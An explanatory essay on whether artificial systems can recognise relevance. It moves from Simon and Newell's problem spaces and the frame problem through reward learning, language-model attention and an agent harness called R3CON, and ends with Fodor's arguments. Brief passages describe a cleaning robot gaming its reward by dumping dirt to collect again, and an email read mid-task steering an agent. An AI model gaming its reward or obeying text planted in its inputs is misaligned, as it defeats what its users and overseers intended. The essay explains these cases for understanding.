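# Can artificial systems recognise what is relevant to a problem?

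## What does it mean for something to be relevant to a problem?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as playing chess, planning a journey or diagnosing an illness. A person or machine doing any of these tasks has far more information available than the task requires. A doctor looking at a rash could ask about the patient's holidays or new washing powder, or about the price of copper. The holidays or the washing powder might explain the rash, but the price of copper almost certainly will not, and a competent doctor does not spend time ruling it out. Since the 1960s, AI researchers have asked how people manage this and whether a machine could, and philosophers of mind have asked the same questions since the late 1970s.

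A fact is relevant when it bears on reaching a goal in a particular situation. The same fact can gain or lose relevance when the goal changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot's job is to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot, but if its job is to clean the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare where the cup stood. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) compares relevance with fitness in biology, since no trait makes an animal fit in every environment and no fact is relevant in every situation.

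### Problems and problem spaces

A problem arises when a person or system is working towards a state of affairs, its goal, and has no immediate way of reaching it. The most influential account of how people and systems solve problems comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon University. From the mid-1950s, they wrote programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and compared the programs' steps with those of people thinking aloud over similar tasks. Their book *Human Problem Solving* distinguished the task environment, which is the task as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is the task as a particular solver represents it.

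A problem space consists of a starting state, a goal state, the actions available to the solver and the constraints on those actions. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the starting state is a pyramid of discs on one of three pegs, and the goal state is the same pyramid on another peg. The only action is to move one disc at a time, and the constraint is that no disc may sit on a smaller one. With four discs there are only 81 possible arrangements, yet adults still find the puzzle hard. Chess has something like 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. Nobody can look through that many, so solvers use rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose a small part of the space to search.

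Simon and Newell studied the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. That leaves nine letters for nine digits, or 362,880 possible assignments. Someone trying five a minute, day and night, would need about 50 days to test them all. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes. They start with the column that has the fewest unknowns, where D + D gives T, so T is 0 with 1 to carry. Each digit they find then narrows down another column.

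Finding what is relevant can be quite tractable within a problem space. The General Problem Solver, another of the pair's programs, compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference and looked up an action that would reduce it. But someone had to set the program up first, and the requirements listed in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) include a table connecting each kind of difference to the actions relevant to it.

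How a solver arrives at a problem space is a harder question, and Simon and Newell conceded that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers. Their own example shows how much the choice of problem space matters. A tennis club is running a knock-out tournament with 109 entrants and wants to arrange the pairings so as to play as few matches as possible. The obvious problem space is the set of all possible draws, which is far too large to search. But each match eliminates one player, and 108 players have to be eliminated, so every draw takes exactly 108 matches. The fact that each match eliminates one player was available from the start, but a solver comparing draws has no particular reason to consider it.

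A problem is well defined to the extent that the solver has a clear starting state, a definite test for success and a complete set of permitted moves. Simon also required that the solver have an accurate picture of what each move does and that all the necessary computation be practicable. Choosing a chess move comes close, because the board shows the starting state, the rules give the permitted moves, and anyone can check for checkmate. "Solve climate change" meets almost none of these conditions. Someone must first decide whether success means a temperature, an emissions total or a bearable life for people on flood plains, and by what year and at whose expense it should be achieved. The possible actions run from carbon taxes to new crop varieties to reflecting sunlight back into space, and nobody can list them all or predict reliably what each would do.

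Simon also classed designing a house as an ill-defined problem, since an architect might consider a dome or an A-frame, in timber, concrete or even ice. He doubted that there was a sharp line between ill-defined and well-defined problems. Even chess becomes ill defined over a whole game, because no player can calculate to the end, and each reply from the opponent forces the player to work out again what the problem is. He thought that practically every real problem starts out ill defined and becomes well defined only when someone prepares it for a solver.

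Solving a problem still takes real thinking after the preparation is done. Simon and Newell pointed out that people who have solved one chess problem already have the problem space for the next, yet still find the next one hard. The disagreement is about the preparation itself. Simon saw no reason to think it required a new kind of process, but Jaeger and colleagues argue that living things can turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones and algorithms cannot. They call this process relevance realization, a term from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, one of the group. Whether they are right depends on whether anything could compute relevance.

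### Relevance and salience

Salience is how strongly something draws a system's processing, whether or not it bears on the goal. Salient things, such as sirens, are often relevant, so people and machines can do fairly well by treating salience as a sign of relevance.

What attracts attention isn't always relevant to a problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) includes a test for language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. The model plays a city guide helping a visitor get to the library. The prompt lists ten things going on nearby, including windows that have suddenly started flashing in a distant building, free ice cream at a shopping mall, mimosa in bloom and late trains. Most people would look at the flashing windows, but these have no bearing on the route unless they mean a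 fire along the way. A later message adds that the path near the café has closed, which is dull news but may affect which way the visitor should walk.

In the same message, the visitor asks to go on from the library to a museum by train. The guide could have ignored the late trains before this request, but now they matter, even though nothing about them has changed.

Oka gave the test to 13 models, five times each, and several of the commercial models scored consistently well. The result is modest because the test supplied the ten facts, and sorting a list of facts is much easier than compiling one from everything that is true of a city.

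### The frame problem

The difficulty of drawing up the list first appeared in 1969, when the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were working out how a machine could plan by logical deduction. The designer would write down statements about the world and the effects of actions, and the machine would prove that some series of actions reached the goal. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and dials it. The proof failed because the premises did not guarantee that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

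The remedy within ordinary logic is to write down everything that each action leaves unchanged. Logicians call these statements frame axioms, and their number grows quickly. Suppose a small world has 10 actions and 20 facts, and each action changes 2 of the facts. Of the 10 × 20 = 200 pairings of an action with a fact, only 10 × 2 = 20 involve a change. The designer has to cover the other 180 with frame axioms, such as "moving the chair does not change its colour" and "painting the chair does not change its position". With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, and still two changes per action, the designer has to cover 99,800 pairings.

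The frame problem, in its original, narrow sense, is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. McCarthy kept to that sense in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), his notes for a workshop on logical solutions.

People seem to rely on a rule of thumb that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic can't express this rule, because a conclusion, once proved, stays proved however many premises one adds, whereas a rule of thumb has to allow exceptions. For example, moving a chair doesn't normally change its colour, but moving it into a vat of paint does. So logicians devised systems in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed a rule of this kind, the frame default. If a fact held before an action, and nothing else the system has concluded contradicts its holding afterwards, the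 system concludes that it still holds. This one rule replaces the 180 statements.

Reiter's rule that things stay the same by default took years to gain trust. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. Naive default reasoning allowed two endings. In one, the victim dies. In the other, the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. Each ending departs from the rule just once after the loading, so the logic had no grounds for preferring the sensible one. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz credits the rule's eventual vindication to research on logic programming and satisfiability solvers (programs that look for a way to make a set of logical formulas all true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now counts the narrow frame problem as more or less solved.

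That verdict covers systems that reason in logic. Language models contain no frame axioms, but they can still run into the problem. *ProRAC* (2025) tested models on three benchmarks of reasoning about actions and found that they sometimes lost track of an object's state or overlooked an action's indirect effects.

### The robot and the bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but fails to infer that pulling out the wagon will also bring out the bomb.

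Its designers build a successor, R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans before it acts. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just begun a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to tell which consequences are relevant and ignore the rest. R2D1 sits outside the door without acting because it is still listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

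Assuming by default that nothing changes without a cause does not solve the problem for any of the robots. A crude version of this default repeats R1's mistake. The description of pulling a wagon covers the wagon but not the bomb, so the robot concludes that the bomb stays in the room. Dennett makes the same point with a midnight snack, where a plan to carry a plate to the table would leave the turkey in the kitchen. A designer can fix this by adding a rule that whatever rests on an object moves with it. The robot can then deduce that the bomb will come along, but it can also deduce any number of other things, and the default does not help it choose which to deduce in the time available.

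Better knowledge would not help either. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every effect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot needs the last figure to save itself, but nothing marks that figure as more relevant than the others.

R2D1 relies on labels, to which Dennett raises an objection from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In ordinary logic, adding a statement can only add conclusions. Statements about what is irrelevant therefore remove none of the useless conclusions and add new ones about their uselessness. The system has to ignore most of what it knows without first examining it.

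McCarthy used a puzzle that shows how people constantly make such judgments. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone hearing this suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle doesn't rule out. If told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and if given the solution, he objects that the boat might leak. Ordinary listeners assume that other things are equal, which saves them work only because they don't have to list those things. Yet they drop the assumption as soon as they hear that the boat has no oars.

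Philosophers also called this wider difficulty the "frame problem", which annoyed some logicians. "Relevance problem" is a clearer name, since the difficulty is how to tell what is relevant without checking everything. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) describes it as the difficulty of explaining how non-magical systems respond to relevance that shifts with the context. Retrieving information quickly is a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone must first see that bananas and mandolins are the things to look up.

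A system can recognise what is relevant without foreseeing everything. Dennett stresses that clever people overlook obvious flaws in their plans, and his robot R1 needed only to foresee the danger from the bomb in time. He thought brains face the same problem, and he credited AI with discovering it.

### Four abilities

"Recognising what is relevant" can mean at least four things, which people tend to do together but a machine might do separately. Suppose a woman asks an assistant program to book her the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday.

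Suppose a user asks a program to find her a train ticket. The cheapest fare requires a railcard, and she has none. The program may need to recognise that this fact is relevant to the goal she gave it. Dennett's robots failed at this because they had a goal but missed the fact that determined whether they would reach it.

A program may also need to work out a goal that its user hasn't stated. If a woman asks for the cheapest train to Leeds, and her calendar shows that her father is having an operation there at two o'clock that day, she surely wants to arrive before two. A program could compare fares perfectly and still put her on a train that arrives at four.

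Another task is choosing which problem to solve. If she has made the same journey nine Fridays running, the question worth working on may be whether her father could have his treatment nearer to her. She has not asked that, and skill with timetables would not lead to it. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) calls this problem-seeking, ties it to human bodily needs, and argues that AI lacks it and follows goals that designers set. One can accept the distinction between seeking and solving problems without accepting that AI can't do the former.

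Finally, a system might treat something as mattering. The program could treat the operation as just another limit on arrival times, like a station that closes at midnight, or as something that counts in its own right. "Mattering" may mean only that the system gives the thing weight in what it does, which an observer can test. It may also mean that something is at stake for the system itself, and behaviour is much weaker evidence of that.

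Two traditions in the study of mind relate these abilities differently. Cognitivism is the view that thinking is computation over internal representations, which are states inside the thinker that stand for things in the world. A classic example is Simon and Newell's work, which uses symbols to represent states and rules to get from one state to the next.

Enactivism is the view that minds arise in living beings that make sense of the world by acting to sustain themselves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the approach to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) state a strong form of its central claim, that the living body, as a system that sustains itself, is part of what cognition consists in.

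A cognitivist can treat the four abilities as separate skills that a program might acquire in any order. Jaeger and colleagues, who draw on the enactive tradition, argue that mattering comes first, because nothing can be relevant to a being for which nothing is good or bad.

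## Who supplies an AI system's goals and its sense of what is relevant?

Even if Jaeger and colleagues are right that nothing matters to a machine, AI systems still work towards goals of some kind and give more weight to some facts than to others. A common view is that people supply the goal and the system only finds the means. This is almost exactly true of the first problem-solving programs but less true of later systems, partly because nobody writes down a modern system's sense of what is relevant, and partly because several people and processes now contribute to its goal.

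### Programs that search

A symbolic search program, such as the General Problem Solver, tries actions until it reaches a state that passes a test for success. Its designer writes the test, the actions and the heuristics.

Suppose a designer writes a program to solve equations such as 7x + 3 = 4x + 12. The designer defines success as a line that reads "x = some number", and lets the program subtract the same quantity from both sides or divide both sides by the same number. The designer also adds a heuristic of comparing the current line with the goal and removing whatever does not belong. The program finds an unwanted 4x on the right and subtracts it from both sides, leaving 3x + 3 = 12. It then subtracts 3, divides by 3 and stops at x = 3. It never subtracts 19 from both sides, although the rules permit it.

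The designer made most of the choices about relevance that the program seems to make, by deciding that stray x terms matter and that subtraction removes them. The program itself contributes by applying those choices to equations the designer never saw. Suppose x is the number of buses a school needs to hire, and another equation gives 3.5. The school needs four buses, but the program stops at 3.5 because nothing in its problem space represents a bus.

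While such a program runs, its subgoals change at every step, but the test for success and the heuristics stay as the designer wrote them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that a chess program can optimise its play without any information about the rest of the world, or even about what chess pieces look like.

### Systems that learn from reward

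In reinforcement learning, the designer no longer has to say which actions are worth trying. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions, to increase its expected total reward. The reward function, which assigns these rewards, has the same role as the test for success in a search program.

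*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, explains that the method relies on the user to define the reward function. This approach rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the case where a designer has the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. In that case, the hypothesis is that for any preferences the designer has, some reward function ranks the agent's possible policies in the same order. The designer's preferences are about what the designer will observe, while the agent receives only a signal.

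Finding that reward function is difficult. Someone who wants a clean kitchen might reward a robot for every gram of dirt it sucks up. A robot that empties its bag onto the floor and starts again will then earn more reward than one that cleans the kitchen and stops.

The agent has to discover by trial and error which features of a situation affect its reward. This can take a very long time, so designers often help. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned from a reward that reflected experts' sense of what was relevant. The experts chose many signals from the game and weighted each by how important they thought it was, checking their opinions against results. In a separate run, OpenAI rewarded an agent only for winning and penalised it only for losing. That agent learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off for a while in the middle of training.

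The reward function normally stays the same while the agent learns, and a trained policy can run without receiving any reward. Müller and Cannon note that even AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, cannot revise its reward function.

Researchers have looked for ways to loosen this arrangement. In *RDA* (2026), an AI system writes the reward function. The system looks for the function R that gives the highest value of

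S(L(E, R), I)

where I is an instruction, E is the environment, L is a learning algorithm that turns an environment and a reward function into a policy, and S scores how well the policy's behaviour matches the instruction. A designer could ask for a robot that walks with a limp and leave the arithmetic to the system. The designer would still be the one who wanted a limp.

The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton sketch a more radical proposal, quoted in the critical post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. They suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and its environment. The reward could then change while the system runs, with the user guiding it.

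### Language models

A language model gets its goals in stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes a very large amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The prediction loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss.

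People choose the training text and the loss function, but they do not tell the network which parts of a passage to use. Training strengthens whatever computations improve prediction, such as those that use "kettle" to predict the end of "She put the kettle on and made a cup of". A model thus acquires a sense of what is relevant from the text of millions of writers who did not intend to supply one.

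Pretraining does not give a language model much of a goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes a newly pretrained model as having no particular goal, except perhaps to predict the next token when prompted. If someone asks such a model a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Preference training comes next. In its best-known form, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and engineers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. Typically, if one reply scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. The engineers then train the language model by reinforcement learning. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) gives the usual objective as

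J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

where x is a prompt from the training set, y is a reply that the model generates using its parameters θ, and R is a reward between 0 and 1. The E stands for the average over prompts and replies. Developers also reward models for solving long problems whose answers a program can check.

These stages make the model likely to be helpful, but the user chooses the task through the prompt and can change it at any time. Unlike a chess program, which cannot switch to draughts on request, the same model can translate a letter and then criticise its own translation in the next message, without any change to its parameters.

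### What an attention weight shows

Relevance can also change with the prompt. Most language models are transformers, which achieve this through an operation called attention. Researchers sometimes treat the weights that attention produces as measures of relevance. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduces them this way, then shows that they are an incomplete measure.

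Suppose a model has read "She poured tea into the" and has to predict the next word. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token so far. It updates the vector for the last token in these steps, shown here for only three of the tokens.

1. The model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of numbers that it learned in training. This gives every token a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query stands for what a token is looking for, the key for what it has to offer, and the value for the content it will pass on.
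2. The model compares the last token's query with every key, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Let the query be (1, 1, 1, 1), and let the keys be (1, 1, 1, 1) for "tea", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "poured" and (1, −1, 1, −1) for "the". The totals are 4, 2 and 0. The model divides each by the square root of the number of entries, which is 2 here, and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e, about 2.72, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each of these by their total, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and they add up to 1.
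4. The model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Each attention head consists of its own set of tables, and a model has many heads in each of its many layers. The tables stay the same after training, but the model calculates new weights for every text. "Tea" gets a weight of 0.67 here and might get almost none in a sentence about shelves, though no designer wrote a rule for this.

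The high weight on "tea" shows that it matched the query better than the other words did, not that it was relevant. Softmax responds only to the differences between scores, so scores of −5, −6 and −7 would give the same three weights. "Tea" could be a very poor match for the query and still get two thirds of the total, as long as the other words matched even worse.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 15 billion parameters gave an average of 46.7% of its attention to the first token in the text, and 83% in one layer. The first token is often just a marker for the start of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) explains that an attention head has to distribute a total weight of one even when nothing in the text is useful to it, and the first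 position usually receives the surplus. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern to a small circuit in the network that works regardless of what the first token means.

Qiu and colleagues largely removed the effect by adding a gate, which multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. This lets a head contribute almost nothing, and the first token's share of attention fell to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues report that some commercial models now have such gates, but that gating did not produce the published result in their own very small test models.

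The weights also don't reflect the size of the values. Real values are long lists of numbers, but suppose they are single numbers, with 0.1 for "tea", 3 for "poured" and 1 for "the". "Tea" then contributes 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.07, while "poured" contributes 0.24 × 3, or about 0.73. "Poured" therefore supplies more than four fifths of the output, even though "tea" has a larger weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT put large weights on punctuation and on the marker that separates two passages, but these added little because their value vectors tended to be small when the weights were large.

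Attention weights are an uncertain guide even to what influenced a model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights inside trained text classifiers and concluded that the weights only "noisily" predict an input's importance.

Even if a high attention weight does reflect a real influence on the output, the input it is assigned to may still be irrelevant. If Oka's city guide sent the visitor past the flashing windows, the windows would have influenced its answer without having any bearing on the way to the library. An attention weight comes closer to measuring salience, so we can't infer relevance from it.

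### Agents in a harness

People run a language model inside a harness to carry out long tasks. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions, and the two together are called an agent. The harness gives the model the provider's system prompt and the user's request. The model splits the request into subgoals and works through them, sometimes handing some to other copies of itself, and the results of each step affect the next.

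*How to Count AIs* lists many sources of goals for an agent like this: the training data, the examples and rewards in preference training, the rewards for checkable tasks, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment. An email that the agent opens halfway through a task is part of the environment and can change what the agent does next. Some harnesses also let the model generate its own tasks. *The Shadow Self* (2026) cites Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, open-source projects in which the model repeatedly writes new goals and prompts itself to act on them.

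A harness also affects what the agent treats as relevant, because it determines what reaches the model and in what order. Most of these choices are rather ad hoc. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) tried to base them on Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization, in which what counts as relevant depends on the task and shifts as the agent learns more. Their harness, R3CON, answers questions about document collections too large for a model to take in at once.

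### A harness for finding what is relevant

R3CON first has a language model summarise each document, keeping only what might help to answer the question. The model then summarises each original document again, this time using the summaries of all the others. It is not given its own earlier summary of that document, because that summary may have missed what was relevant.

In the second phase, the model proposes a data structure that suits the question, such as a table, a hierarchy or a graph, and fills it in from the original documents. In the last phase, a coding agent (a model that can write and run programs) uses the summaries and structured data to work out the answer.

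Theologitis and colleagues illustrate this with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of diaries, letters, newspaper cuttings and a ship's log. They split it into 46 documents and asked how many people Dracula killed, directly or indirectly, on the voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were. They counted 13, including all nine people aboard the *Demeter* and four more in England.

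The captain's death is one of the harder ones to find. He is still alive at the end of his log, where he writes that he will tie his hands to the wheel when his strength fails. A newspaper reports that the ship came in with an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm. On the first pass, R3CON's summary of the newspaper mentions a dead helmsman. On the second pass, when the summary of the log is also available, R3CON identifies him as the captain. For this question, the model chose to list deaths on the voyage separately from those during the stay in England, with the cause of each death and a supporting quotation.

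Theologitis and colleagues also tested nine existing systems, and all of them got the *Demeter* deaths wrong. One made a separate table for each document, and its table for the log left out the captain's plan to tie himself to the wheel, so later steps could not connect him with the corpse. Another kept running notes as it read the documents in order. It recorded the disappearances before reaching any evidence against Dracula, but had dropped them by the end.

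On CorpusQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers draw on hundreds of documents, R3CON got 70.64% right, compared with 50.76% for the best of its nine rivals. On Loong, which uses academic papers, financial reports and legal cases, it got 37.43% right, compared with 29.01%. Eight of the nine rivals ran on the same model as R3CON, so most of the improvement must have come from how the harness organised the material. R3CON gained 27 percentage points on CorpusQA's financial questions but almost nothing on Loong's legal cases.

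The theory may deserve less credit than the scores suggest. Removing the summaries lowered R3CON's scores by about 18 points on CorpusQA and 13 on Loong, so the question-specific reading clearly helps. But accuracy was about as high without the second round of summaries, the part that most resembles Vervaeke's account, even though the model then summarised each document without knowing what was in the others. This isn't a clean test, because the model still has all the summaries when it returns to every document to fill in the data structure.

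A far more capable model than the one in R3CON can also do nearly as well without any of this. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 70% on CorpusQA when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5, but it cost 3.7 times as much.

The designer of the equation solver decided which features of a problem mattered, whereas R3CON's model finds the relevant passages for each new question and chooses how to arrange them. In Simon and Newell's terms, it builds part of its own problem space. People still supply the question, the documents and the procedure. Theologitis and colleagues fixed the order of the phases and the number of rounds. They also wrote the prompts, including one stating that a document often becomes useful only in the light of others. R3CON has no step for finding a 47th document or judging whether Dracula's victims are worth counting.

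### Does the goal always come from outside?

| System | Source of the goal | Source of relevance | What can change while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic search | The designer's test for success | The designer's actions and heuristics | Subgoals |
| Reinforcement learning | The designer's reward function | Training, often with hints in the reward | Usually neither goal nor relevance; an adaptive reward could change both |
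| Language model | Pretraining, preference training and the prompt | Patterns learned from text, applied to the prompt | The goal, with each prompt; attention weights, with each text |
| Agent in a harness | All of these, plus the system prompt, memory and environment | The model and the harness | Subgoals, tasks and what the agent has picked out as relevant |

The claim that the goal comes from outside the system needs little qualification for symbolic search. The designer supplies the goal, knows what it is, and can be sure the program will work towards nothing else.

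With reinforcement learning, the claim holds for the reward function but less well for what the agent learns to do. The owner of the kitchen robot supplied every part of its reward and never wanted it to empty its bag on the floor. Training produced that behaviour from the reward and the environment. So a goal can come entirely from outside the system without anybody intending it.

A language model's user gives it a goal, but tendencies from its training can interfere with that goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs,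 and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key.

Nobody had asked the model to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that associations from training, where keys are usually worth having, compete with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained what the key was for.

The claim that an AI system's goals are given from outside is hardest to apply to agents in a harness. Every one of their goals traces back to people, through training text, rewards or prompts. Even the tasks that an Auto-GPT agent sets itself follow from an aim that a person gave it. But the people involved may be millions of writers, a company, a user and whoever sent the last email the agent read. *How to Count AIs* concludes that, even at best, no human will know an agent's precise goals. If the claim means that somebody chose the goal and could tell you what it is,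 it is often false of these agents.

An AI system does not choose its own goals, but neither does an animal, which never chose to find sugar pleasant, for example. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts AI, where an engineer provides the reward function, with biology, where evolution over many generations is the ultimate source of motivation. Anyone who thinks machines cannot have goals of their own therefore has to explain why a goal from evolution can belong to an animal when a goal from an engineer cannot belong to a machine. One possible explanation is that animals have bodies to maintain. On the theories the paper favours, an animal's rewards derive from its need to keep its temperature, blood sugar and the like within survivable limits, and a language model has no such need.

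## Can relevance be computed?

Even if we accept that a machine's goal can come from an engineer, the machine still has to find the facts relevant to that goal. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that no algorithm, meaning a step-by-step procedure that requires no judgement, could do this in general.

One of the best-known arguments came from Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who helped to create the theory it challenges, the classical computational theory of mind. This is a form of cognitivism in which representations resemble sentences and computation responds only to their form, much as a calculator responds to the shapes of numerals without knowing what numbers are.

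### Any belief may bear on any other

Fodor thought that the theory suited fairly self-contained processes, which he called modules, such as early vision or working out the grammar of a sentence. Each module uses a limited stock of information. Deciding what to believe or what to do has no such limit, and he thought that the theory broke down there. In 2000 he gave the example of someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. His argument goes roughly like this:

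1. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Whether to take the umbrella depends on the clouds, but it may also depend on a promise to lend the umbrella to a neighbour.
2. So nobody can fix in advance which beliefs a thinker will need for a decision.
3. A thinker has far too many beliefs to search through all of them every time a question comes up.
4. A shortcut that searches only some beliefs needs a boundary between those worth searching and the rest, and to draw the boundary well, one must already know what is relevant.
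5. So this kind of thinking probably isn't computation.

In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and the neuroscientist Bernard Baars point out that Fodor never showed that the search would take too long. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows impractically fast as the problem gets larger, and a large store of information does not by itself make a problem intractable. A computer can find one item among a billion in sorted order with about 30 comparisons, because each comparison rules out half of the remaining items.

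Some relevant facts are harder to find because they are not stored in memory. They follow from a person's beliefs, but the person has never inferred them, and there is no limit to the inferences a person could make. Shanahan and Baars reply that people don't make all of these inferences, so a theory of human thought need not explain how they could.

These replies deal with the size of the store but don't explain how a thinker knows what to look up, which is the difficulty with the bananas and mandolins. Shanahan and Baars therefore suggest that no single process has to know. They draw on Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialist processes run at once and compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others.

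Their example is someone who sees an elephant in an inkblot. A single central process would have to check whether the blot was a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In a global workspace, a process that responds to elephant shapes is always running, and a suitable blot triggers it. The irrelevant specialist processes don't respond, so nothing has to examine and reject them one by one, as Dennett's third robot did.

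Programs that reason by analogy give some idea of how much computation can be avoided. One of them, MAC/FAC, looks for past cases that resemble a new one by running a quick, crude comparison on every stored case and then comparing the few best matches carefully. With enough processors working in parallel, its running time depends on how complicated the cases are and hardly at all on how many there are. An earlier program, ARCS, is less encouraging. In the worst case on an ordinary computer, doubling the number of stored cases can quadruple part of its running time, and Shanahan and Baars concede that this is worrying when the store is very large.

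A larger weakness is that each specialist still has to respond to the right things. Shanahan and Baars mention that a designer could have every process rate its own relevance and let the highest rating win, but something has to make those ratings sensible. Resemblance is enough for an inkblot, but it is a poor guide to the promise to the neighbour, which doesn't resemble clouds. The workspace explains how a system could weigh many facts at once, but how well it weighs them depends on evolution, learning or whatever else has tuned the specialists.

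### Relevance that depends on everything else

Another of Fodor's arguments concerns context. The belief that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. So how much a belief complicates a plan depends on the rest of the plan. But the belief's representation has the same form in both plans, and according to the classical theory, computation responds only to form. Fodor concluded that computation could not capture the difference, in which case faster searching would not help.

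Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, call this argument self-defeating. Fodor defined a belief's simplicity as whatever determines how much the belief complicates any theory it is added to. He then assumed that if this property did not change with context, the belief would have to complicate every theory equally. But an unchanging property can have different effects in different surroundings. A gram of matter has very little effect on the moon, but the same gram might trigger the collapse of a star that is already close to it.

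Ludwig and Schneider also use squares to make the point. Three square tiles arranged in an L form a shape with six sides. Adding a fourth tile in the notch produces a simpler shape, a large square with four sides. Adding the same tile against the middle tile of a row of three turns a shape with four sides into one with eight. In both cases, anyone who knows the tile and the arrangement can calculate the result.

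Attention in a language model also works this way. The attention weights, whatever they measure, change with the surrounding words, but the learned parameters used to compute them stay the same. A fixed computation can therefore respond to context.

Ludwig and Schneider treat the relevance problem as an empirical puzzle about how a computer could find the relevant facts quickly enough. They do not think they have solved it, but they see no reason in principle why research couldn't.

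### How good are people at this?

People often miss what is relevant. Chess beginners lose pieces even though everything they needed to foresee the loss was on the board. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used such mistakes to answer Fodor, arguing that if people use rough shortcuts that sometimes fail, a machine may too.

Fodor answered that a shortcut still has to include some information and leave out the rest, and that human error doesn't explain how people make this selection as well as they do. This is a fair point, since chess players see most of the threats that matter, and a theory that predicted only their mistakes would leave that unexplained. But because people do make mistakes, a machine has a lower standard to meet. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a dissertation on Fodor's argument, traces the argument to a norm of rationality that nobody could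 satisfy, and recommends replacing that norm with an achievable one.

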